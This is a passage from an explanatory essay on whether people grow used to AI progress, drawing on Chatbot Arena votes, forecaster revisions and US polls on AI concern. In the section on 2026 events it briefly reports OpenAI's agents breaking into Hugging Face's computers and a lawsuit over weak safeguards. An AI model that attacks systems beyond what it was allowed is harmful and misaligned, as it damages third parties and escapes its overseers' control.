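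Voters' standards rose almost exactly enough to offset the models' progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all votes that rejected both answers was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. The simple rule for a moving baseline predicts a similar result when progress is steady.

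### Harder questions, altered models and a new voting page

Voters may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used an AI model's labels, which marked the difficulty of every request in seven ways. They also checked whether companies had quietly altered their frozen models, for example by adding hidden instructions or a length limit, and whether changes to the voting page had encouraged people to reject more answers.

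| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| All votes, adjusted for language, subject and difficulty of the request | 1.63 points |
| Easy single requests in English | 1.30 points |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 points |
| Pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 points |

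The rise appears in every check in the table, but it is about 40% smaller in the strictest one. Programmers changed the voting page 56 times, and that check measures only the gradual movement between those changes. It probably also removes some real change in the voters, since many of the periods between page changes lasted only a few days. When the researchers looked at the 11 largest page changes, rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points, no more than around dates with no major change.

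The requests are harder to rule out as an explanation for the trend, because the public data don't include their text. The researchers calculated that the unrecorded features of the requests would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain it away. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes a perfect description of the requests could explain, and it falls to about three times under the most generous assumption they tried. A better check would be to show people the same saved answers to the same requests a year apart.

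### Correcting the drift with frozen models

Frozen models can also be used for comparison. Suppose rejections of one company's model rise by 6 points in a spring when rejections of other frozen models rise by 5. Only 1 point of the rise is specific to the company's model, and the other 5 come from a change that affected every model.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 frozen models that had received many votes. Seventeen seemed to get significantly worse, and the average apparent decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's results. The average decline shrank to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still seemed to be getting significantly worse.

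A company could use the same method to tell whether complaints that its chatbot has "got dumber" reflect a change in the chatbot or in users' expectations. It would need to keep some old models running and have users judge them alongside the current one. The researchers recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected figures, because the uncorrected ones capture a real drop in satisfaction among users who now need more from AI.

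### A higher standard without a forgotten past

The voters chose to compare chatbots in their free time, so they may have raised their standards faster than most people have. The data also end in August 2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents became widely available. Standards may have risen faster since then, or levelled off.

Nobody recorded what other AI the voters had used, so the cause of the rise is uncertain. The average quality of the site's models rose almost in a straight line over those months, so anything else that grew steadily, such as news coverage of AI's mistakes, would fit the votes about as well.

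Researchers also cannot tell from the votes whether people have raised their standards or are checking answers more closely. A voter who has repeated a chatbot's invented fact to her boss may start to check every claim. She would then notice errors she used to miss, even though she demands no more accuracy than before. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in answers and counting how many of the errors people spot.

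Even if standards did rise, that doesn't mean the voters forgot anything. A voter can reject an answer from GPT-4 in 2024 and still remember being amazed by the model in 2023.

The votes suggest that recent experience affects how people judge AI, which makes them good evidence for the first half of the premise. They are weaker evidence for the second half, since a voter may reject an old model's answer because she finds the newest models extraordinary. The votes also concern the quality of answers, so they don't show whether anyone has become more relaxed about what AI could do to a power station.

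### When a solved problem stops counting as intelligence

People noticed a similar tendency in earlier decades and named it the "AI effect". Once a machine can do something that seemed to require intelligence, people decide that it didn't. The article *AI effect* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists chess, speech recognition and image interpretation as examples. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

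Skycak's *The Cycle of AI* describes the pattern repeating roughly every 20 years. Around 1960, a program that searched through possible actions to reach a goal counted as AI, but by 1970 it was just called search. The same happened to programs that chained if-then rules between 1980 and 1990, and to programs that learned patterns from statistics between 2000 and 2010. The dates are approximate and the list is partly a joke, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

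The writer Pamela McCorduck pointed out that other fields absorb AI researchers' successes, which leaves the researchers with the problems they haven't solved. Someone who judges AI only by what is still called AI will therefore see mostly failures, however much computers can do.

The AI effect concerns what people count as intelligence, so it could occur without any shift in their baselines. A chess fan may deny that a chess program is intelligent while knowing how much stronger it is than the programs of her childhood. Her new definition of intelligence may also be an improvement. People once assumed that anyone who could play brilliant chess must be clever in general, and a program that could only play chess gave them a good reason to drop that assumption.

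One way to separate learning from excuses is to have people write down in advance what would change their minds. When a machine passes the test, they must accept the result or explain what was wrong with the test. In *Where are those goalposts?*, the blogger nickdrozd admits to having run out of places to move the goalposts some months before an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May 2026. The post adds that, several years earlier, many people would have accepted such a result as definite proof of intelligence.

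### The same request, 21 months apart

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, started the newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2022. To make AI progress visible, he compared the AI of that month with the AI of 21 months later in *Change blindness* (2024). He asked old and new image generators for the same picture, an otter using wifi on a plane. The new picture took no longer to make than the old one, and he could turn it into a video in another 75 seconds. He made the same comparison for music, using a description that Google had published for a system that astonished many people in early 2023.

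Mollick's test for language models comes from a 1965 book by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which an inventor challenges a machine to write a poem about a haircut. The poem must have six rhyming lines, and every word must begin with S. GPT-3's attempt broke the rule with words such as "attic" and made no sense. By the summer of 2024, Claude 3.5 could write such a poem, though Mollick thought it wasn't quite as clever as the one by Lem's translator.

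Mollick chose the examples himself and showed one result for each, so we can't tell from them how much AI had improved on average. The poem is the most useful example because anyone can check whether every word begins with S. People may disagree about whether a picture looks better, especially if their standards have changed.

The same post also shows that a person can make two comparisons at once. Mollick wrote that things had changed very quickly since 2022, but also that language models had "seemed a bit stuck" at the level of GPT-4 since 2023. He remembered the earlier progress and still found the recent steps small. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model the month after the post.

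Despite its title, the post doesn't show that its readers had overlooked the change. Mollick could have tested this by asking them to describe the 2022 picture before he showed it to them. If readers who had used image generators in 2022 described a much better picture than the real one, that would have been a sign of personal amnesia. Readers who described it accurately might simply have enjoyed the reminder.

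### Used to AI, or ignoring it

In his 2025 essay, Altman wrote of today's AI that "most of us are pretty used to it". He observed that people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and very quickly began to wonder when it would write a beautiful novel. He also thought expectations and capabilities would rise equally quickly, much as they had on Chatbot Arena.

Altman's examples describe people who want more, not people who have forgotten what came before. He also asks readers to think back to 2020 and consider how the AI of 2025 would have sounded then, so he expects them to remember what things were like. As the head of OpenAI, he has an interest in presenting rapid progress as something people can live with.

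Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that Altman's claim did not hold for most people, and probably not even for Altman's own readers. Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living but had not had time to work out everything OpenAI's latest model could do. He thinks people are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses for AI, take those for granted, ignore the rest, and then tell themselves they are used to AI.

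Showing people what the best model can do would help test the two descriptions, since it will startle them if they have been ignoring AI but not if they are used to it. Mowshowitz's version would weaken the first premise of the argument for under-reaction more than it supports the second, because people can't compare each step with the last if they aren't watching.

Altman and Mowshowitz may each be right about different people. The regular voters on Chatbot Arena were paying attention to AI, and their standards rose. Mowshowitz's description probably fits the larger number of people who use a chatbot for a few familiar jobs. He also concedes part of Altman's point, since he finds it "super weird" that people can talk to language models at all and thinks people get used to weird things remarkably quickly. A person could easily take conversation with a computer for granted and have no idea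 that it can also run a week-long software project.

Children who have talked to computers for as long as they can remember might never be surprised by AI. They have no earlier world to compare it with, and they may develop generational amnesia unless someone describes that world to them. The newcomers to Chatbot Arena are weak evidence for this, because they arrived with higher standards than earlier voters but could still remember life without AI.

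"Never" is also too strong. Growing up with AI raises a child's baseline, but a model that goes well beyond it can still surprise her. She will probably find AI as dull as a light switch if it stays at about the level she knew at six, but she could be astonished at sixteen if it improves as much in the next ten years as it did in the last four. She would lack a sense of how far AI had come before she was six, though her teachers could give her some of that with old recordings and comparisons like Mollick's.

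### Forecasts can rise while surprise falls

A person's forecast for AI can change while their idea of what is normal stays the same. Two people may both see today's AI as an ordinary office tool, but one expects it to remain so and the other expects it to take over the office's work within three years.

In surveys in August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

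Nearly four in ten members of the public surveyed expected something by 2030 that would have sounded like science fiction in 2022, which doesn't suggest that people see only a series of dull updates. But each group answered only once, so the surveys can't show whether either had raised its expectations.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a Forecasting Research Institute panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later. An average can change merely because different people answered, as *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) points out, and asking the same people both times avoids this. The panel rated impact on a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, and agriculture is a 9. It also predicted when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human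 expert eight hours.

| Group | Expected impact, summer 2025 | Expected impact, spring 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 2028 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 2037 |

Experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts, while the public's hardly changed. Most individual experts and superforecasters still changed little: 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. An unchanged forecast isn't evidence of a shifting baseline, since someone who expected rapid progress and then saw it would have no reason to change their answer.

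The shorter-term forecasts show a clearer error. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task any model could do with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the experts expected in eight months had already happened.

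The experts' prediction implies that the time horizon would double about every 216 days. Greenblatt gives a historical average of around 210 days for METR's more familiar 50% horizon, but only 135 days for 2025. At the 2025 pace, 1.5 hours would have become about 5.6 hours by the end of December. The experts may not have calculated it this way, but their answer implied growth close to the long-run average and well below the recent trend. They would have done better here to give recent experience more weight.

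### Forecasters who follow the record

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its forecasts and the reasons for changing them. Its scenario *AI 2027* described month by month how AI might progress. During 2025, three of its researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI to later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then compared the scenario with what had happened and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75% as more data arrived.

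The forecasts soon moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and were somewhat more confident because their methods had improved.

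Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

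All of them now expect that 2027 will bring an AI researcher good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously been the most bullish of them, giving a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or the middle of 2028.

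These forecasters are unlikely to have forgotten earlier AI, since they wrote down their expectations and graded them. They were still surprised, because they had expected fast progress and it was even faster. Similarly, the person in the worked example anticipates a steady trend and notices only a change of pace.

The record did give them a specific number to be surprised by. Greenblatt used it the same way after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. He had seen reasonably good arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, and GPT-5's was a little over two. But he also saw from METR's data that progress that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, at a time when many reviewers thought it was slowing.

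It is unclear whether people who follow long records adjust their forecasts more than people who rely on daily use. The superforecasters, who habitually check past trends, revised theirs more than the public did, but they also started below the experts and may have been catching up. Anthropic's staff, whose forecasts are the highest of all, have both kinds of information, since they work with AI every day and see internal results before anyone else. They also chose to join a company that expects AI to transform the world.

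They may also get more impressive results from AI in their daily work. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of Americans who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Even if she has never looked at a graph of AI progress, a programmer whose afternoon's work now takes 20 minutes has good reason to forecast further change, much more than a nurse who uses a chatbot only to tidy her emails.

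An experiment could separate the two influences. Researchers would recruit people who use AI every day and show a random half of them METR's time horizons since 2020. Everyone would then forecast the best model's time horizon a year ahead, and again after the next few releases. If the record matters, a disappointing release should lower forecasts less among the people who saw the record. The researchers would also need to score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, because the spring survey shows that a person can stay close to the long-run trend and still be badly wrong.

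## Has alarm about AI faded or grown?

Polls that repeat the same question over several years can test the third premise of the argument for under-reaction, which is that people's alarm depends on how unusual each step seems, not on how advanced AI has become.

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the 50% time horizon grew from 5 minutes to about a working week. If people habituated to AI, their alarm should have stayed flat or fallen. If alarm tracked capability, it should have risen a lot. If it responded to shocks, it should have jumped after incidents and then faded.

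General concern about AI, fear of catastrophe and AI's priority as a political issue need separate measures, because someone may dislike seeing AI everywhere without expecting a catastrophe, or think a catastrophe likely but vote based on food prices. Good measures are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys give only a snapshot. The longer series here come from American polls, so they can't show whether people elsewhere reacted the same way.

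### Concern about AI in daily life

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
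|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

In June 2026, 3,488 people answered Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), for a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021.

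Nearly all the overall rise came between mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the start of August 2023. The total has stayed within two points of its 2023 level since, although AI has improved greatly.

Overall concern held steady from 2023 to 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. If a quarter of the 2026 sample belonged to the older group, the margin of error for that group would be a little under 4 points, so the fall is probably real. Most people aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were already in that age group in 2023, so people entering the group are unlikely to explain the fall.

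The share of these older adults who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the shift must have been towards being equally excited and concerned. Some may have got used to AI, while others may have found it useful and kept worrying about it.

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University shows a dip in concern that Pew's doesn't. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 again changed the most, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

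In YouGov polls, the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It was 46% in a poll of 1,099 people conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

These questions are too coarse to show how worried people are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and now lies awake worrying about AI would give Pew the same answer both times. A flat line could therefore hide either growing or fading alarm among people who were already worried.

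### Twelve thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure feelings about AI less directly, by asking about 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%, while only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

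The researchers measured how human AI seemed by using a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "he is a teacher" is much more likely than "it is a teacher". They measured warmth and competence by using a computer to compare each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

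The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period, and the average warmth score rose by 41%. People increasingly compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Perceived competence fell by 8%, even though the models were improving. Rising standards could explain the drop, and people's standards were rising on Chatbot Arena in the same months.

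The warmth result is easy to overrate. The scores run from −1 to 1, so a 41% rise from a low score can be a small change. The computer scoring also produced some odd results, such as rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. And people were asked how AI works, which gave them little reason to mention their fears.

The participants may also have been unusually relaxed about AI. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a more representative one, using the same survey in late 2024. The Prolific participants saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. They were also more than twice as likely to have had a conversation with an AI (64% against 29%).

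Still, people's metaphors for AI grew warmer around the time Gallup's measure of harm was falling. Many Americans may well have become more comfortable with AI between 2023 and early 2025, but if so, the change didn't last.

### Fear of extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first poll, which YouGov described in 2023, had 20,810 participants. The November 2023 poll had 1,989 (YouGov, 2023), and the later polls with available sample sizes had about 1,100 each. The figure for late 2024 comes from a MarketingProfs report.

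| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 2023, first poll | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Fear of extinction fell by about ten points and then almost fully recovered. With margins of error near 4 points, neither change is likely to be chance alone, but the polls also differed. The first had three questions and covered all adults, while the 2026 poll had dozens of questions about AI and covered citizens. Earlier questions in the 2026 poll may have put some respondents in a gloomier mood. The share who were "very" concerned was 19% in the first poll and 18% in 2026.

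A separate American survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), run by the research group Sentience Institute, suggests a steadier rise. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported on its 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 participants in total. The institute found that people expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021. Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. Pauketat and colleagues found 66% support in November and December 2024.

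That last wave almost coincided with YouGov's lowest reading for fear of extinction. The two series can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. A person might want to ban sentient AI for the AI's own sake, or because she finds the idea creepy, without expecting it to kill anyone.

Polls from autumn 2026 found greater alarm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which most respondents believed AI could destroy humanity.

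Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with YouGov's series, so the 28-point difference does not measure a rise. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than the claim that AI will end the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it in 2026.

### Before and after the events of 2026

If a shock changes opinion, answers to the same question should differ just before and just after it. The best data come from a panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which interviewed the same 1,241 people twice. It first interviewed them in February and March 2026, before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and again in June and July.

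Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the average change in these people's own answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Opinion | Change in points | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |

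So Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have made people expect more harm from AI, or at least not for long. These interviews wouldn't show a jump in April that had faded by June. Many people may never have heard of the model, or may have heard only that the company was being careful with it. Demand for more regulation may have risen slightly, but the confidence interval for the change just includes zero.

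The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, too early to show how people reacted to that month's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, before and after Mythos Preview and the break-in. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March.

Questions about daily life may be a poor measure of alarm, though. Someone could be horrified that AI agents had attacked another company's computers and still expect a chatbot to be useful for recipes. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test, but there is no result from before July to compare it with.

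There are hints that the break-in alarmed people. Lambert found that even people who paid little attention to AI had heard of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The same month, YouGov reported growing concern in its headline, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

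The mathematics results of 6 October are even harder to assess. Two days later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC). Hardly any respondents can have been reacting to the manuscripts. The scientists AFP interviewed that month expressed shock, but they understood what the models had proved. A voter who has never heard of the exponential time hypothesis has little reason to be alarmed by its disproof.

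To find out whether alarm decays, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same questions every few weeks. If they waited four months between interviews, they could not distinguish a shock that fades in a month from no shock.

### Voters and the president

People who fear AI often don't treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

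About 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and exactly 25% of all voters thought this but didn't rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both. So only around one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely (2/27 ≈ 7%) put AI among their top two issues, hardly more than among voters in general. The figure is rough because of rounding, but the true share would be no more than about one in ten.

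Jain's title suggests that these voters don't care, but the numbers don't show that. An issue has to beat others to reach the top two, so AI can stay low on the list while people grow more worried about it. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share naming it had just reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). Voters may also rank AI low because they see no candidate who would do anything about it. Fortune notes that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

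After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

Opposition to data centres has grown, but this does not seem to reflect growing alarm about AI itself. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in almost all of them. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points in four months, while the same people's expectations of harm from AI stayed flat. Opposition rose among both Republicans and Democrats, and among both heavy and light users of AI.

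President Trump changed his tone about AI within weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

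His remarks don't fit simple habituation, because he became more willing to talk about risk as AI became more familiar. They don't fit a quick reaction to the break-in either, since he called the danger a hoax about two months after it. He may have become more worried, or he may have noticed the polls before an election. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, so agreeing with them carried little political risk.

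In November, four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI over it, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lawsuits take time to prepare, so the filing date is a poor guide to when alarm peaked.

### Jobs, electricity bills, children and campaigns

Concern about AI may have risen since 2025 for reasons other than its growing capability, most obviously fear for jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) to about 70% in March 2026.

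Worry about jobs could explain much of the change among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected job losses rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16. Young adults have the most working years ahead of them.

Polls differ on whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. But in YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned that they could lose their job, hours or pay because of AI was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in spring 2026, and it barely changed in between.

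Worry about jobs doesn't explain the fear of extinction very well. The share of people who feared extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, but the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

Fear for jobs is only partly a rival explanation. An accountant who worries because AI can now do her accounts is responding to what AI can do, as the tracking view predicts. Her worry would count against that view only if it had another cause, such as a weak economy that she blamed on AI.

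Electricity bills and pollution are more clearly separate from AI's capabilities, since a data centre uses the same amount of power whether its models do harmless or dangerous work. Concern about AI's environmental impact grew over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). These concerns could explain the ballot measures, but probably not why more people feared extinction in June 2025.

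Parents may also worry about their children's chatbots. In the Annenberg survey, 61% of people expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online, compared with 58% for jobs and 48% for the environment. Annenberg asked about children only in the summer wave, so the survey didn't measure whether this worry had grown.

Candidates also campaigned on AI in 2026, which may have made voters more worried or may have been a response to existing worry. In a September YouGov survey, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious. A gap that wide suggests party loyalty affects people's answers. But Pew's surveys showed that under-30s had become more concerned by June 2025, long before the autumn campaign, so campaigning can't be the whole explanation.

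### Reasons to stay calm

People who haven't become more alarmed may have good reasons, one of which is that AI helps them. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. Among heavy AI users, 72% expected a positive effect.

Heavy users are calmer about AI in general. In the summer wave, 29% of them expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Habituation could explain this gap, but it could equally be that people who dislike AI avoid it. People who say they know more about AI aren't always calmer. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

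Some people may simply have judged that the risk is low. Suppose a man heard in 2023 that AI might soon end the world, and partly believed it. By the end of 2024, nothing of the kind had happened. He worried less because his prediction had failed, not because he had stopped noticing danger. His reasoning would be sound if the warning had been about the models of 2023, but weaker if it had been about much stronger future models.

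Other people may not believe that AI is improving much. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare in ten years. These are the shares who answered "much better" or "somewhat better".

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
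| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |

Going by these answers, the public expects AI to improve less in the next decade than it did in most recent years. People who believe that have little reason to become more alarmed, so their calm isn't necessarily a sign of habituation.

The answers may be less firm than they look. In the same poll, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. According to the AIMS survey, the typical American even expects superintelligence within about five years. Many people probably don't have a settled forecast and work one out when a pollster asks.

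Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Far fewer should have given that answer if people's baselines had fully caught up with the pace of progress.

### Which prediction fits

Alarm about AI was higher in 2026 than before ChatGPT but about the same as in 2023. Two survey series fell and then recovered, and young adults became much more concerned as AI became more familiar, so alarm didn't fade steadily. It didn't closely track AI capability either. Over three years, the best models went from five-minute tasks to week-long ones, while Pew's total didn't change and Gallup's and YouGov's each ended a point lower.

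People's worry could still be tracking how capable they think AI is. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI was worse than people at several tasks. The share who said it was fell most for driving a car, financial advice and medical advice, but only by 7, 6 and 5 percentage points. If most people think AI has improved only slightly, it makes sense that they are about as worried as before.

The shock pattern fits 2023 best. Concern jumped within months of ChatGPT's launch, and fear of extinction and Gallup's measure of harm then declined. But Pew's total barely declined, and the recovery that had begun by June 2025 didn't follow any single event as obvious as ChatGPT's launch.

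The third premise fits the ups and downs better than simple habituation. If the baseline keeps moving, surprise depends on the pace of progress, so alarm should fall when progress seems slow and rise when it speeds up. For about a year after March 2023, no model clearly overtook GPT-4, and even Mollick thought language models seemed a bit stuck. Fear of extinction fell by 7 points between November 2023 and the end of 2024, although the models hadn't got weaker. That fear recovered in 2025, when time horizons were growing faster.

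That gives the premise some support, but the timing matches only loosely, and most of the public wasn't following time horizons. Alarm could also have fallen because an initial shock faded, or because people reacted sensibly to warnings that hadn't come true. The recovery is even weaker evidence, because faster progress also means higher capability, so alarm should rise whether people respond to the pace of progress or to the level of capability.

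If progress stalled for a couple of years while AI remained highly capable, it would be easier to tell whether people are alarmed by what AI can do or by how fast it is improving. If alarm stayed high, people would be responding to the level AI had reached. If alarm faded while the same models could still break into the same computers, that would be strong evidence that people get used to AI's capabilities.

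## Does gradual release prepare society or dull its response?

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that people will cope better with powerful AI if it reaches them a step at a time. Its approach, "iterative deployment", is to release gradually stronger AI systems so that society can adapt. According to the argument for under-reaction, the same small steps make people complacent. Which view is right depends largely on whether that argument's last two premises are true, namely that public and official action depends on alarm and that nothing else makes up for a lack of it.

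### OpenAI's case for small steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made the case for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that this would give people and policymakers time to understand what was happening, try the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were fairly low. The company also trusted feedback from real use more than plans made in advance, because it thought most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

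Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added the argument that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it made sense to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. For example, it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

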